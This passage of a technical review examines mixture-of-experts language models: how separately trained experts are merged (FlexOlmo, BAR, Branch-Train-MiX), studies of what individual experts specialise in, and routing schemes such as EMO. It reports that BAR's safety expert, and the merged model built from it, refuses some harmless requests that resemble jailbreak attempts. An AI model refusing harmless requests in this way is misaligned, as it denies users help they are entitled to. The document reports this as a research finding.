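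FlexOlmo did better on average than any single expert or earlier merging method. The version of Branch-Train-MiX in the table is weaker than the original because Shi and colleagues restricted its final stage to public data.

The last two rows compare FlexOlmo, whose experts were trained separately, with a mixture trained on all the data at once. With equal computing power, FlexOlmo led by 1.5 points, a small margin given that each test used only 100 questions per subtask. With equal data, joint training led by 3.7 points overall and by almost 10 on code, but it took about twice as much computing power.

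When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without the anchor, the experts diverged too far from one another and from the public model. The average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and the mathematics score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

The merged model matched the mathematics expert but kept only about three quarters of the code expert's improvement over the public model. This comparison is only a rough test of whether merging preserves an expert's behaviour, because the experts that Shi and colleagues tested alone were ordinary models in which every layer could change. Some of the loss on code may come from freezing the attention layers rather than from merging.

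With all seven private datasets, FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and runs four of its eight experts on each token. It averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tests, compared with 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge and 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement over the public model as 41 percent, but these averages imply about 24 percent. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

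### Separate experts in post-training

The experts described so far all learned to predict text. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave in particular ways, proved harder to divide among experts. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, using a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already finished post-training and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

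As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains in a mixture of two alongside a frozen anchor expert. Training has up to three stages:

| Stage | What the expert learns from | Which experts | Shared layers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Large amounts of text on the subject | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | All four | Embeddings and output layer |
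| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Mathematics, code | All |

Morrison and colleagues found that freezing all the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, made the experts much worse. They suggest that training on more text mainly adds knowledge, which the feed-forward layers can hold, while post-training must also change which earlier tokens the model attends to and teach it new special tokens.

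Their ablations support part of this explanation. The tool-use expert has to produce special tokens that mark a function call. If the embeddings, which represent each token at the input, and the output layer, which scores each token as the next one, are both frozen, new tokens keep their untrained values. The expert scored 20.3 on tool use with these layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen, compared with 19.6 for a model without tool-use training.

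In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward did not rise while the shared layers were frozen. This shows that the expert needed changes outside its feed-forward parts, but it doesn't show which changes, because the successful version unfroze everything. Morrison and colleagues think attention matters most.

At the end of training, each expert has its own version of some shared layers, but the merged network has room for only one. BAR averages the versions. It then trains the routers on 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, with everything else frozen. The overall score in these results also covers knowledge, reasoning and chat:

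| Model | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Matching expert before merging | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | – |
| BAR | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, routers trained after merging | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 46.7 |
| One model retrained on all subjects, without mid-training | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 47.8 |
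| One model retrained on all subjects, with mid-training | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

In the second and third rows, the merged model scores within a point of each expert on that expert's own subject. This is the clearest case of preserved behaviour among the mergers of language-model experts. Experts could also be replaced. When Morrison and colleagues swapped in a better code expert, averaged the shared layers and retrained the routers, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and most other scores changed by less than half a point.

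The anchor expert did less well, although its parameters never changed. The chat score fell from 48.9 for the initial model to 38.7 for BAR. Retraining a single model lowered it only to about 43 or 44.

Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training also protects safety, because later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would otherwise erode it. BAR's safety score of 94.0, compared with 92.8 and 90.4 for the retrained models, fits this claim, but the gaps are modest and the models differ in several other ways.

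### When experts need to change what they share

FlexOlmo's experts fit together because the shared layers stay frozen while each expert is trained. BAR's experts can't learn without changes to those layers, so merging them means reconciling changes that suited different experts. Averaging the weights does this crudely. Suppose an attention weight starts at 1.0, and reinforcement learning moves it to 1.4 in the mathematics run and to 0.8 in the code run. It stays at 1.0 in the tool-use and safety runs, where attention is frozen. The average of the four values is 1.05, which keeps little of either change.

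It is therefore surprising that merging did so little harm. One possible reason is that the shared layers changed only slightly. BAR's learning rate in reinforcement learning was less than a hundredth of the rate in supervised fine-tuning, and mid-training, which probably changes a model most, did not change the shared layers. Another possibility is that the experts needed attention layers that could change while they were learning, but came to depend less on the exact weights those layers ended up with. Merging the same experts with the original attention layers would help distinguish these explanations.

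Averaging failed almost completely when the models had moved further apart. Morrison and colleagues also trained four ordinary models through all the stages, including mid-training, and averaged every parameter. The merged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 36.9 when the same procedure left out mid-training. Branch-Train-MiX is an intermediate case, because it keeps the feed-forward parts separate but averages attention layers that were free to change at every stage. Experts with more freedom can become better at their own subjects, but they are harder to combine. Branch-Train-MiX scored 6 points higher than BAR in mathematics but 18 points lower in code.

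Under the tests, each expert's own feed-forward parts have an isolated update in BAR, because no other expert's loss changes them. The attention layers trained with them do not, because BAR averages those layers across the experts. Although no gradient passes between the training runs, the mathematics and code losses both affect the averaged layers that the two experts use.

### Different data and different objectives

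The experts in DEMix, Branch-Train-Merge, Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo all learn from the usual next-token prediction loss and differ only in their training data. Different data can still give two experts different targets. If "phone" follows "cell" 90 percent of the time in one owner's data and 10 percent of the time in another's, the two experts minimize their losses by predicting different probabilities for "phone". But when the earlier text reveals which kind of document it is, a single network can make both predictions correctly, so the two losses do not have to conflict. The experts' objectives in these four methods are less separate than those in SADE, an image classifier whose three experts learned from the same images with different losses.

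BAR goes further in its last stage, where it rewards the mathematics expert for a correct final answer and the code expert for code that works when run. The tool-use and safety experts receive no reward and only imitate examples. These measures of success differ, much like those of Drexler's services, but one model could do well on all of them. The experts all share some general fine-tuning examples, because without them the mathematics expert's chat score fell from 40.9 to 15.7.

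The safety expert's aim comes closest to conflicting with those of the other experts. It refuses dangerous requests far more reliably than the initial model, but it also refuses some harmless ones. On one test of harmless requests that resemble attempts to bypass safeguards, it scored 88.4, while the other three experts scored 99 or more. The merged model scored 88.0, so it inherited the safety expert's excessive caution as well as its useful refusals. The model retrained on all subjects without mid-training scored 98.8 on the same test. On HarmBench, a test of dangerous requests, that model scored 87.5 and BAR scored 90.0. Joint training gave the better balance here, perhaps because one model could learn from both kinds of example which requests to refuse.

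None of these experiments merges experts with opposed objectives, such as one that writes deceptive text and another that detects it. The good results on preserving behaviour come from merging experts with mostly compatible skills.

### What router training changes after merging

A shared loss can return once the experts are in the same network. How much it changes depends on the method:

| Method | How the experts train | What a shared loss trains after merging |
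|---|---|---|
| DEMix | With attention layers that learn from all sources at once | Nothing |
| Branch-Train-Merge | As whole models | Nothing |
| Branch-Train-MiX | As whole models | The whole network |
| FlexOlmo | With frozen shared layers | Nothing, or the routers |
| BAR | With shared layers that unfreeze in stages | The routers |

In the usual form of Branch-Train-MiX, the experts are no longer updated separately after the merge, so any of them can start to correct another's errors. Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025), who present *MixtureKit*, a software library for merging models, say that training only the routers takes less compute but gives slightly worse results. They consider full training necessary for the best results because the averaged layers need repair.

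Training only the routers on the shared loss changes very little of the network. In FlexOlmo, each router has 4,096 parameters for each of the eight experts, so the routers in all 32 layers have about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. The frozen experts cannot learn to compensate for one another, but the routers can still learn to weight the experts' outputs so that their errors cancel. Routers in earlier layers also affect each later expert's input, since they determine which experts' outputs reach it.

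Training the routers on a mixture of data can also favour general performance over an expert's own subject. In FlexOlmo with eight experts, this training raised the score on five general question-answering tests from 53.2 to 59.8 but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5, without any change to the experts.

BAR's results depend even more on its routers. The scores above come from running all five experts on every token. Running four gave scores nearly as good, but when the routers could choose only two, mathematics fell from 56.2 to 23.4 and code from 49.9 to 19.3. The mathematics score was then no better than the initial model's, and the code score was only 7.5 points better. Most likely, the routers often choose the wrong pair, since the mathematics expert had scored 55.8 in a mixture of two and the averaged attention layers work well when all five experts run. An expert's trained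 behaviour can therefore survive merging but still depend on a router that learned from a shared loss.

### What a merged expert still shares

A merged expert depends on the rest of its network much more than services that exchange only text depend on each other. Such services share little beyond a language, so a translation service can replace its whole model without anyone retraining the services that use it. An expert's input is a list of several thousand numbers whose meaning comes from the base model, and its output must take the same form. The layer then adds this output to those of other experts, some of which never ran alongside it in training. People cannot easily read these numbers, so they cannot check an expert's contribution as they would check a translation.

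The experts also share a base model, so they inherit any faults in its attention layers. FlexOlmo's owners can freely add or withdraw experts, but only those trained on the common anchor. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading BAR's anchor model currently requires retraining every expert.

Branch-Train-Merge is much closer to a set of services. Its experts are complete models that share no layers, and the system combines only their predictions for the next token. The experts need the same list of possible tokens, but on text like their training data they hardly need to have started from a common seed model. However, several whole models may have to run for each prediction, and they cannot combine their knowledge within a layer. FlexOlmo's higher scores suggest that combining knowledge this way is useful.

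Branch-Train-Stitch, which Chamma and colleagues include in their library, keeps the base model and every expert whole and frozen, and trains only small layers that connect them. These layers pass internal activations in both directions between the base model and the experts. Each expert keeps the parameters it learned from its own loss, but the activations it receives from the base model change its inputs. All the models also have to fit in memory at once.

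## Measurements of experts in models trained on one loss

In most mixtures of experts, developers train the router and all the experts together, usually on the loss for predicting the next token plus a small balancing loss, without deciding what each expert should do. Researchers can find out what each expert has learned to do by recording which experts run on which text, looking inside the experts, and switching some of them off.

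Such measurements show an expert's function, which is what it does in the finished network. Its objective is the loss that trained it. Suppose that, after training, one expert in the council's network runs mainly on letters about planning and another mainly on letters about bins. The two experts have different functions, but the same department loss and urgency loss trained both, so different functions are not evidence of separate objectives.

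### A small group that runs on every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that experts specialise much less than people assume. They studied three open models. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have 64 routed experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128. They ran the models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the weight the router gave each expert and listed the experts with the highest averages. Each list had as many experts as the layer runs on one token, six for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight for the other two.

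The lists of eight experts hardly changed from one domain to another. The researchers compared them using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.87 in all three models. Two lists have a similarity of 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight, so most pairs of domains differed by one expert or none.

Wang and colleagues call the experts that rank consistently high across domains a "standing committee". Each committee had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5 percent of the router's total weight, while the share in OLMoE ranged from 14.5 to 44.0 percent. Common words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly activated the same committee members in at least three of the nine domains, whereas chemical symbols and financial terms went to a changing set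 of other experts. A committee formed among DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts even though the model also has two shared experts that run on every token, which its designers added so that the routed experts could specialise.

The researchers normally recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, which could make the lists look more alike than they would at other tokens. In a second test, on web text in ten languages, the researchers again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but the members often differed from those on MMLU. In 6 of the 14 layers with results for both datasets, the two committees shared no experts. The evidence that a few experts dominate is therefore stronger than the evidence that the same few dominate on every kind of input.

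Switching off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy on MMLU from 39 percent to 12, 9 or 3 percent, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. The researchers did not compare this with switching off other experts that carry similar weight, so it is unclear whether that would lower accuracy as much.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, found similar concentration in DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of its 64 routed experts on each token. Within each type of text, a few experts accounted for more than half of the routing decisions. Using only the highest-weighted expert for each token raised perplexity by 5 percent. The network's internal state also stayed very similar, but some similarity was inevitable because both versions included everything the earlier layers had contributed. Because the highest-weighted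 expert can differ from token to token, the small rise in perplexity is as compatible with many specialists handling different tokens as with one dominant group.

### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. They first studied individual neurons in 12 models, some mixtures and some ordinary networks. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, from the activity of 1 to 64 neurons. A single neuron was often enough in a mixture, while ordinary networks usually needed more. However, they tried every expert in every layer and kept the best result. This gave mixtures many more chances to contain a good neuron, which may account for part of the difference.

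Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. An expert that the router picks may still output something close to zero, so routing counts can overstate its contribution. They instead measured the size of each expert's output after multiplying it by the gate. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages with the largest contributions and wrote a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to distinguish ten passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE.

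Many of the labels describe narrow operations. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine". Some experts specialize in a domain, such as patents and court citations or the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are best described by fine-grained tasks, whether or not those tasks belong to one domain.

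To test the labels, they chose 30 experts from OLMoE at random and wrote 20 new sentences for each. For example, an expert labelled as completing idioms should run on the second "the" in "the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. Only 8 of the 64 experts run on each token, so a randomly chosen expert would be among those eight about one time in eight. The same experts did not run on 80 percent of the sentences written for other experts, but this is weak evidence for the labels, since a randomly chosen expert would not run 87.5 percent of the time.

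The labels are therefore informative, but they are based on the 20 passages where each expert contributed most. An expert that closes brackets in those passages could do something else in most of the text it processes.

### Neurons inside the experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation by domain in the neurons. They studied six models, including versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. To measure a neuron's importance for a group, they multiplied the router's weight for its expert, the neuron's activation, and the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the expert's output, then combined the products over all the tokens. They selected the most important 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer.

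When each group of text was split in half and the selection repeated, the two halves shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15 to 24 percent, and random selections would share about 6 percent. The selection depended on the format of the task as well as its subject. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended tasks on matching material, and the two formats shared 35 percent of their neurons on average, compared with more than 60 percent within a format.

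On average, 13 to 23 percent of the experts in a layer held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important for only one particular group. The router also sent these experts a larger share of the tokens on that group's text than on other text, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the experts served several domains, and the specialised neurons for one domain were spread over many experts.

Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a neuron scores higher if its expert runs more often. Correcting for how often each expert ran weakened the pattern but did not remove it. The typical correlation between where a domain's neurons were and where the router sent that domain's tokens fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

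### How the measures can disagree about one model

Wang and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all studied versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the choice of models cannot explain why their conclusions differ. The measures themselves can. Suppose an expert with 100 neurons runs on 60 percent of the tokens in legal texts and 60 percent of those in mathematical texts:

- A routing count shows that the expert has no preference between the two domains, and it would probably qualify for the committee.
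- Ten of its neurons are important for legal text and a different ten for mathematics, so a selection of neurons shows complete specialisation.
- Its largest outputs all come at the end of formulas, so its label is "closes brackets in formulas".

All three descriptions are correct. They cover how often the expert runs, which of its neurons matter, and what it does when it contributes most, but none of them identifies the loss that trained it.

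Zhou and colleagues also followed OLMoE's neurons through pre-training. Between one saved version of the model and the next, the ranking of experts by importance barely changed, with a typical correlation of 0.990. The correlation for neurons was somewhat lower, at 0.939, and between the first and last versions it was only 0.337. The neurons' functions changed a great deal while the model was trained throughout to predict the next token, so a change of function does not require a change of objective.

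### Hebrew and English

Languages are a useful test of specialisation because the same passage can exist in two of them, which rules out differences in subject. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, passed 1,300 pairs of matching Hebrew and English texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano, a model of similar size from Nvidia. For each expert, they compared the router's average weight on Hebrew tokens, *h*, with its average weight on English tokens, *e*:

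language index = (*h* − *e*) / (*h* + *e*)

They counted an expert as Hebrew-specific if the index was above 0.1 and English-specific if it was below −0.1. At the cutoff, the expert gets about 22 percent more weight in one language than in the other, so "specific" here can mean a fairly mild preference. The researchers then trained both models further on a mixture of about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English and repeated the measurement:

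| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 21.9% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3, after further training | 17.2% | 14.8% | 68.0% |
| Nemotron, original | 14.1% | 12.5% | 73.4% |
| Nemotron, after further training | 0.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The original models, trained on far less Hebrew than English, sent Hebrew tokens to a narrow set of experts in their last layers. Further training reduced this concentration in Qwen3 and largely removed it in Nemotron. Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that the shared experts may now specialise in something other than language, such as syntax or subject matter, but they did not measure this.

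The percentages probably understate how many experts favour one language, because the researchers averaged each expert's index over all the layers. Expert 5 in one layer has no connection with expert 5 in another, so if one strongly favours Hebrew and the other English, their average is close to zero and the pair counts as shared. A separate comparison of each layer, which avoided this problem, showed that the two languages' routing differed most in the deepest layers, even after the further training.

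The original training and the further training both used next-token prediction, and no expert had a separate loss for Hebrew or English. The proportion of language-specific experts changed with the mixture of text, so an expert's specialization in a language is a poor guide to its training objective.

### How routers and experts come to match

Experts can specialise without anyone assigning them roles because of how they and the router learn. Ahrac and colleagues showed that each token that trains an expert moves the expert's input weights and its row of router weights along the same direction. Over many tokens, both sets of weights accumulate the inputs that the expert has processed, though in different proportions.

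Suppose an expert has mostly received inputs close to (1, 0). Its row of router weights might now be (3, 0), and the input weights of one of its neurons might be (2, 0). For an input of (1, 0), the router's score is 3 and the neuron's activation, before any further processing, is 2. For an input of (0, 1), both are zero. The router has learned to pick the expert for inputs that strongly activate it, although no loss compares the router's scores with the expert's activations.

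Ahrac and colleagues compared router scores with the strength of experts' responses in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In all three models, experts responded more strongly to inputs with higher router scores. In OLMoE, the researchers also removed the direction of the router's weights from the selected experts' inputs, one layer at a time, without changing which experts ran. In 15 of the 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the same experts' weights. This is good evidence that the experts use the same information the router uses to select them.

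They then replaced the learned router with a simple rule. Each expert keeps a running average of the inputs it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages are closest to it in direction. An adjustable bias keeps the load even. No loss trains this router, yet a model of about a billion parameters reached a training perplexity of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of bias. The rule did worst on rare words and on tokens that fell between two groups. The researchers tested only one model size, but at that size, grouping similar inputs achieved most of what a learned router does. Experts can evidently divide up the work without separate objectives or a loss for the router.

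### Balanced use without specialisation

*Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that an even load is a different property from specialisation, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that the experts have divided the work well. Suppose a network with two experts learns two equally common tasks. Each expert gets half of the examples whether the router picks an expert at random or sends each task to a different expert. A balancing loss therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, although the experts specialise only in the second case.

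Gradient-aligned routing adds a loss that trains only the router and rewards it for grouping examples with similar gradients. The reward for each expert is the squared length of the sum of its examples' gradients, divided by the number of examples. Suppose two examples have the gradient (1, 0), two have (0, 1), and two experts get two examples each. If each expert gets a matching pair, its gradients add up to a vector of length 2, so it contributes 2² / 2 = 2 and the total reward is 4. If each expert gets one example of each kind, its gradients add up to (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, so it contributes 2 / 2 = 1 and the total is 2.

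Li and colleagues tested gradient-aligned routing on five mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. Compared with training on the task losses alone, it raised accuracy by 1.07 percentage points in one group of experiments and by 1.10 points in another, where the base models were frozen and the experts were LoRA adapters. In the second group, they also measured how much of each expert's gradient came from its main task. Gradient-aligned routing raised this share, whereas ordinary balancing losses made the load more even but left the share almost unchanged. The accuracy gains are small, and nobody has shown that they extend to training a large language model from scratch.

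These experiments had a loss for each task, so routing matters more. If an expert received examples of only one task, no other task's loss would change it, and routing would isolate its updates much as a gradient mask can. The expert would still not have a loss of its own, because it would learn from a loss on the combined output of all the experts that ran on those examples.

### EMO and a shared pool for each document

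If the experts in an ordinary mixture specialise, developers might hope to keep the ones for mathematics and delete the rest. This usually fails, because a mathematical text also contains commas and common words, and the experts that handle those may not be the ones that handle equations. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a mixture in which groups of experts can work alone. It learns from the same next-token prediction loss as an ordinary mixture, with the usual balancing terms, but all the tokens in a document have to use one pool of experts:

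1. In each layer, the router calculates a probability for every expert on every token in the document.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document, and the experts with the highest averages form the pool.
3. Each token then uses the experts in the pool that have the highest probabilities for that token.

Take a layer with four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token. A document about biology contains these three tokens:

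| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "enzyme" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "binds" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The pool contains experts A and B. An ordinary mixture would send "the" to expert C, but here it has to go to B, which has a higher probability than A. A and B therefore learn to handle the common words in biology texts as well as the technical ones. In a legal document, the pool might be C and D, and "the" would go to C.

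EMO has 128 experts in each layer, one of which runs on every token, and uses 8 per token. The size of each document's pool of experts varies at random, so that the model learns to work with both small and large pools. A load-balancing loss calculated over only a few documents pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts, which works against keeping them within a pool. The researchers therefore calculated the loss over a much larger set of documents, where different pools can even out the load between them.

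With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse on four of five sets of tests than an ordinary mixture with the same architecture and training data. On the fifth, MMLU, EMO scored 42.8 percent and the ordinary mixture 42.4. The largest gap was on school mathematics problems, where EMO scored 12.0 percent and the ordinary mixture 13.9.

The difference was much larger when the researchers kept only part of each model. For each subject area in MMLU and a harder version of it, they used a few sample questions to find the experts with the highest average routing probabilities and deleted the others. The scores fell by about this many percentage points:

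| Experts kept | EMO | Ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 15 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on MMLU, so neither full model is far above chance. A loss of 15 points on that test would leave the ordinary mixture at about 27 percent, removing almost all of its advantage over guessing. A loss of 3 points would remove about a sixth of EMO's advantage.

The selected groups of experts in EMO corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and code, while experts in the ordinary mixture responded more to prepositions and punctuation. EMO formed these groups using only the boundaries between documents, without subject labels and without training experts on separate collections of text as FlexOlmo's data owners do.

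EMO's experts still don't have their own losses or receive isolated updates. Each expert learns from the whole network's prediction error and can belong to the pools of many documents on different subjects. The routing constraint changed which experts had to work together, and that was enough to produce functions that developers can separate, even though the experts share one objective. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected groups after extracting them from the full model, and EMO kept its advantage. A group has its own loss only at that stage, because the other experts have been deleted and no longer contribute to the output.
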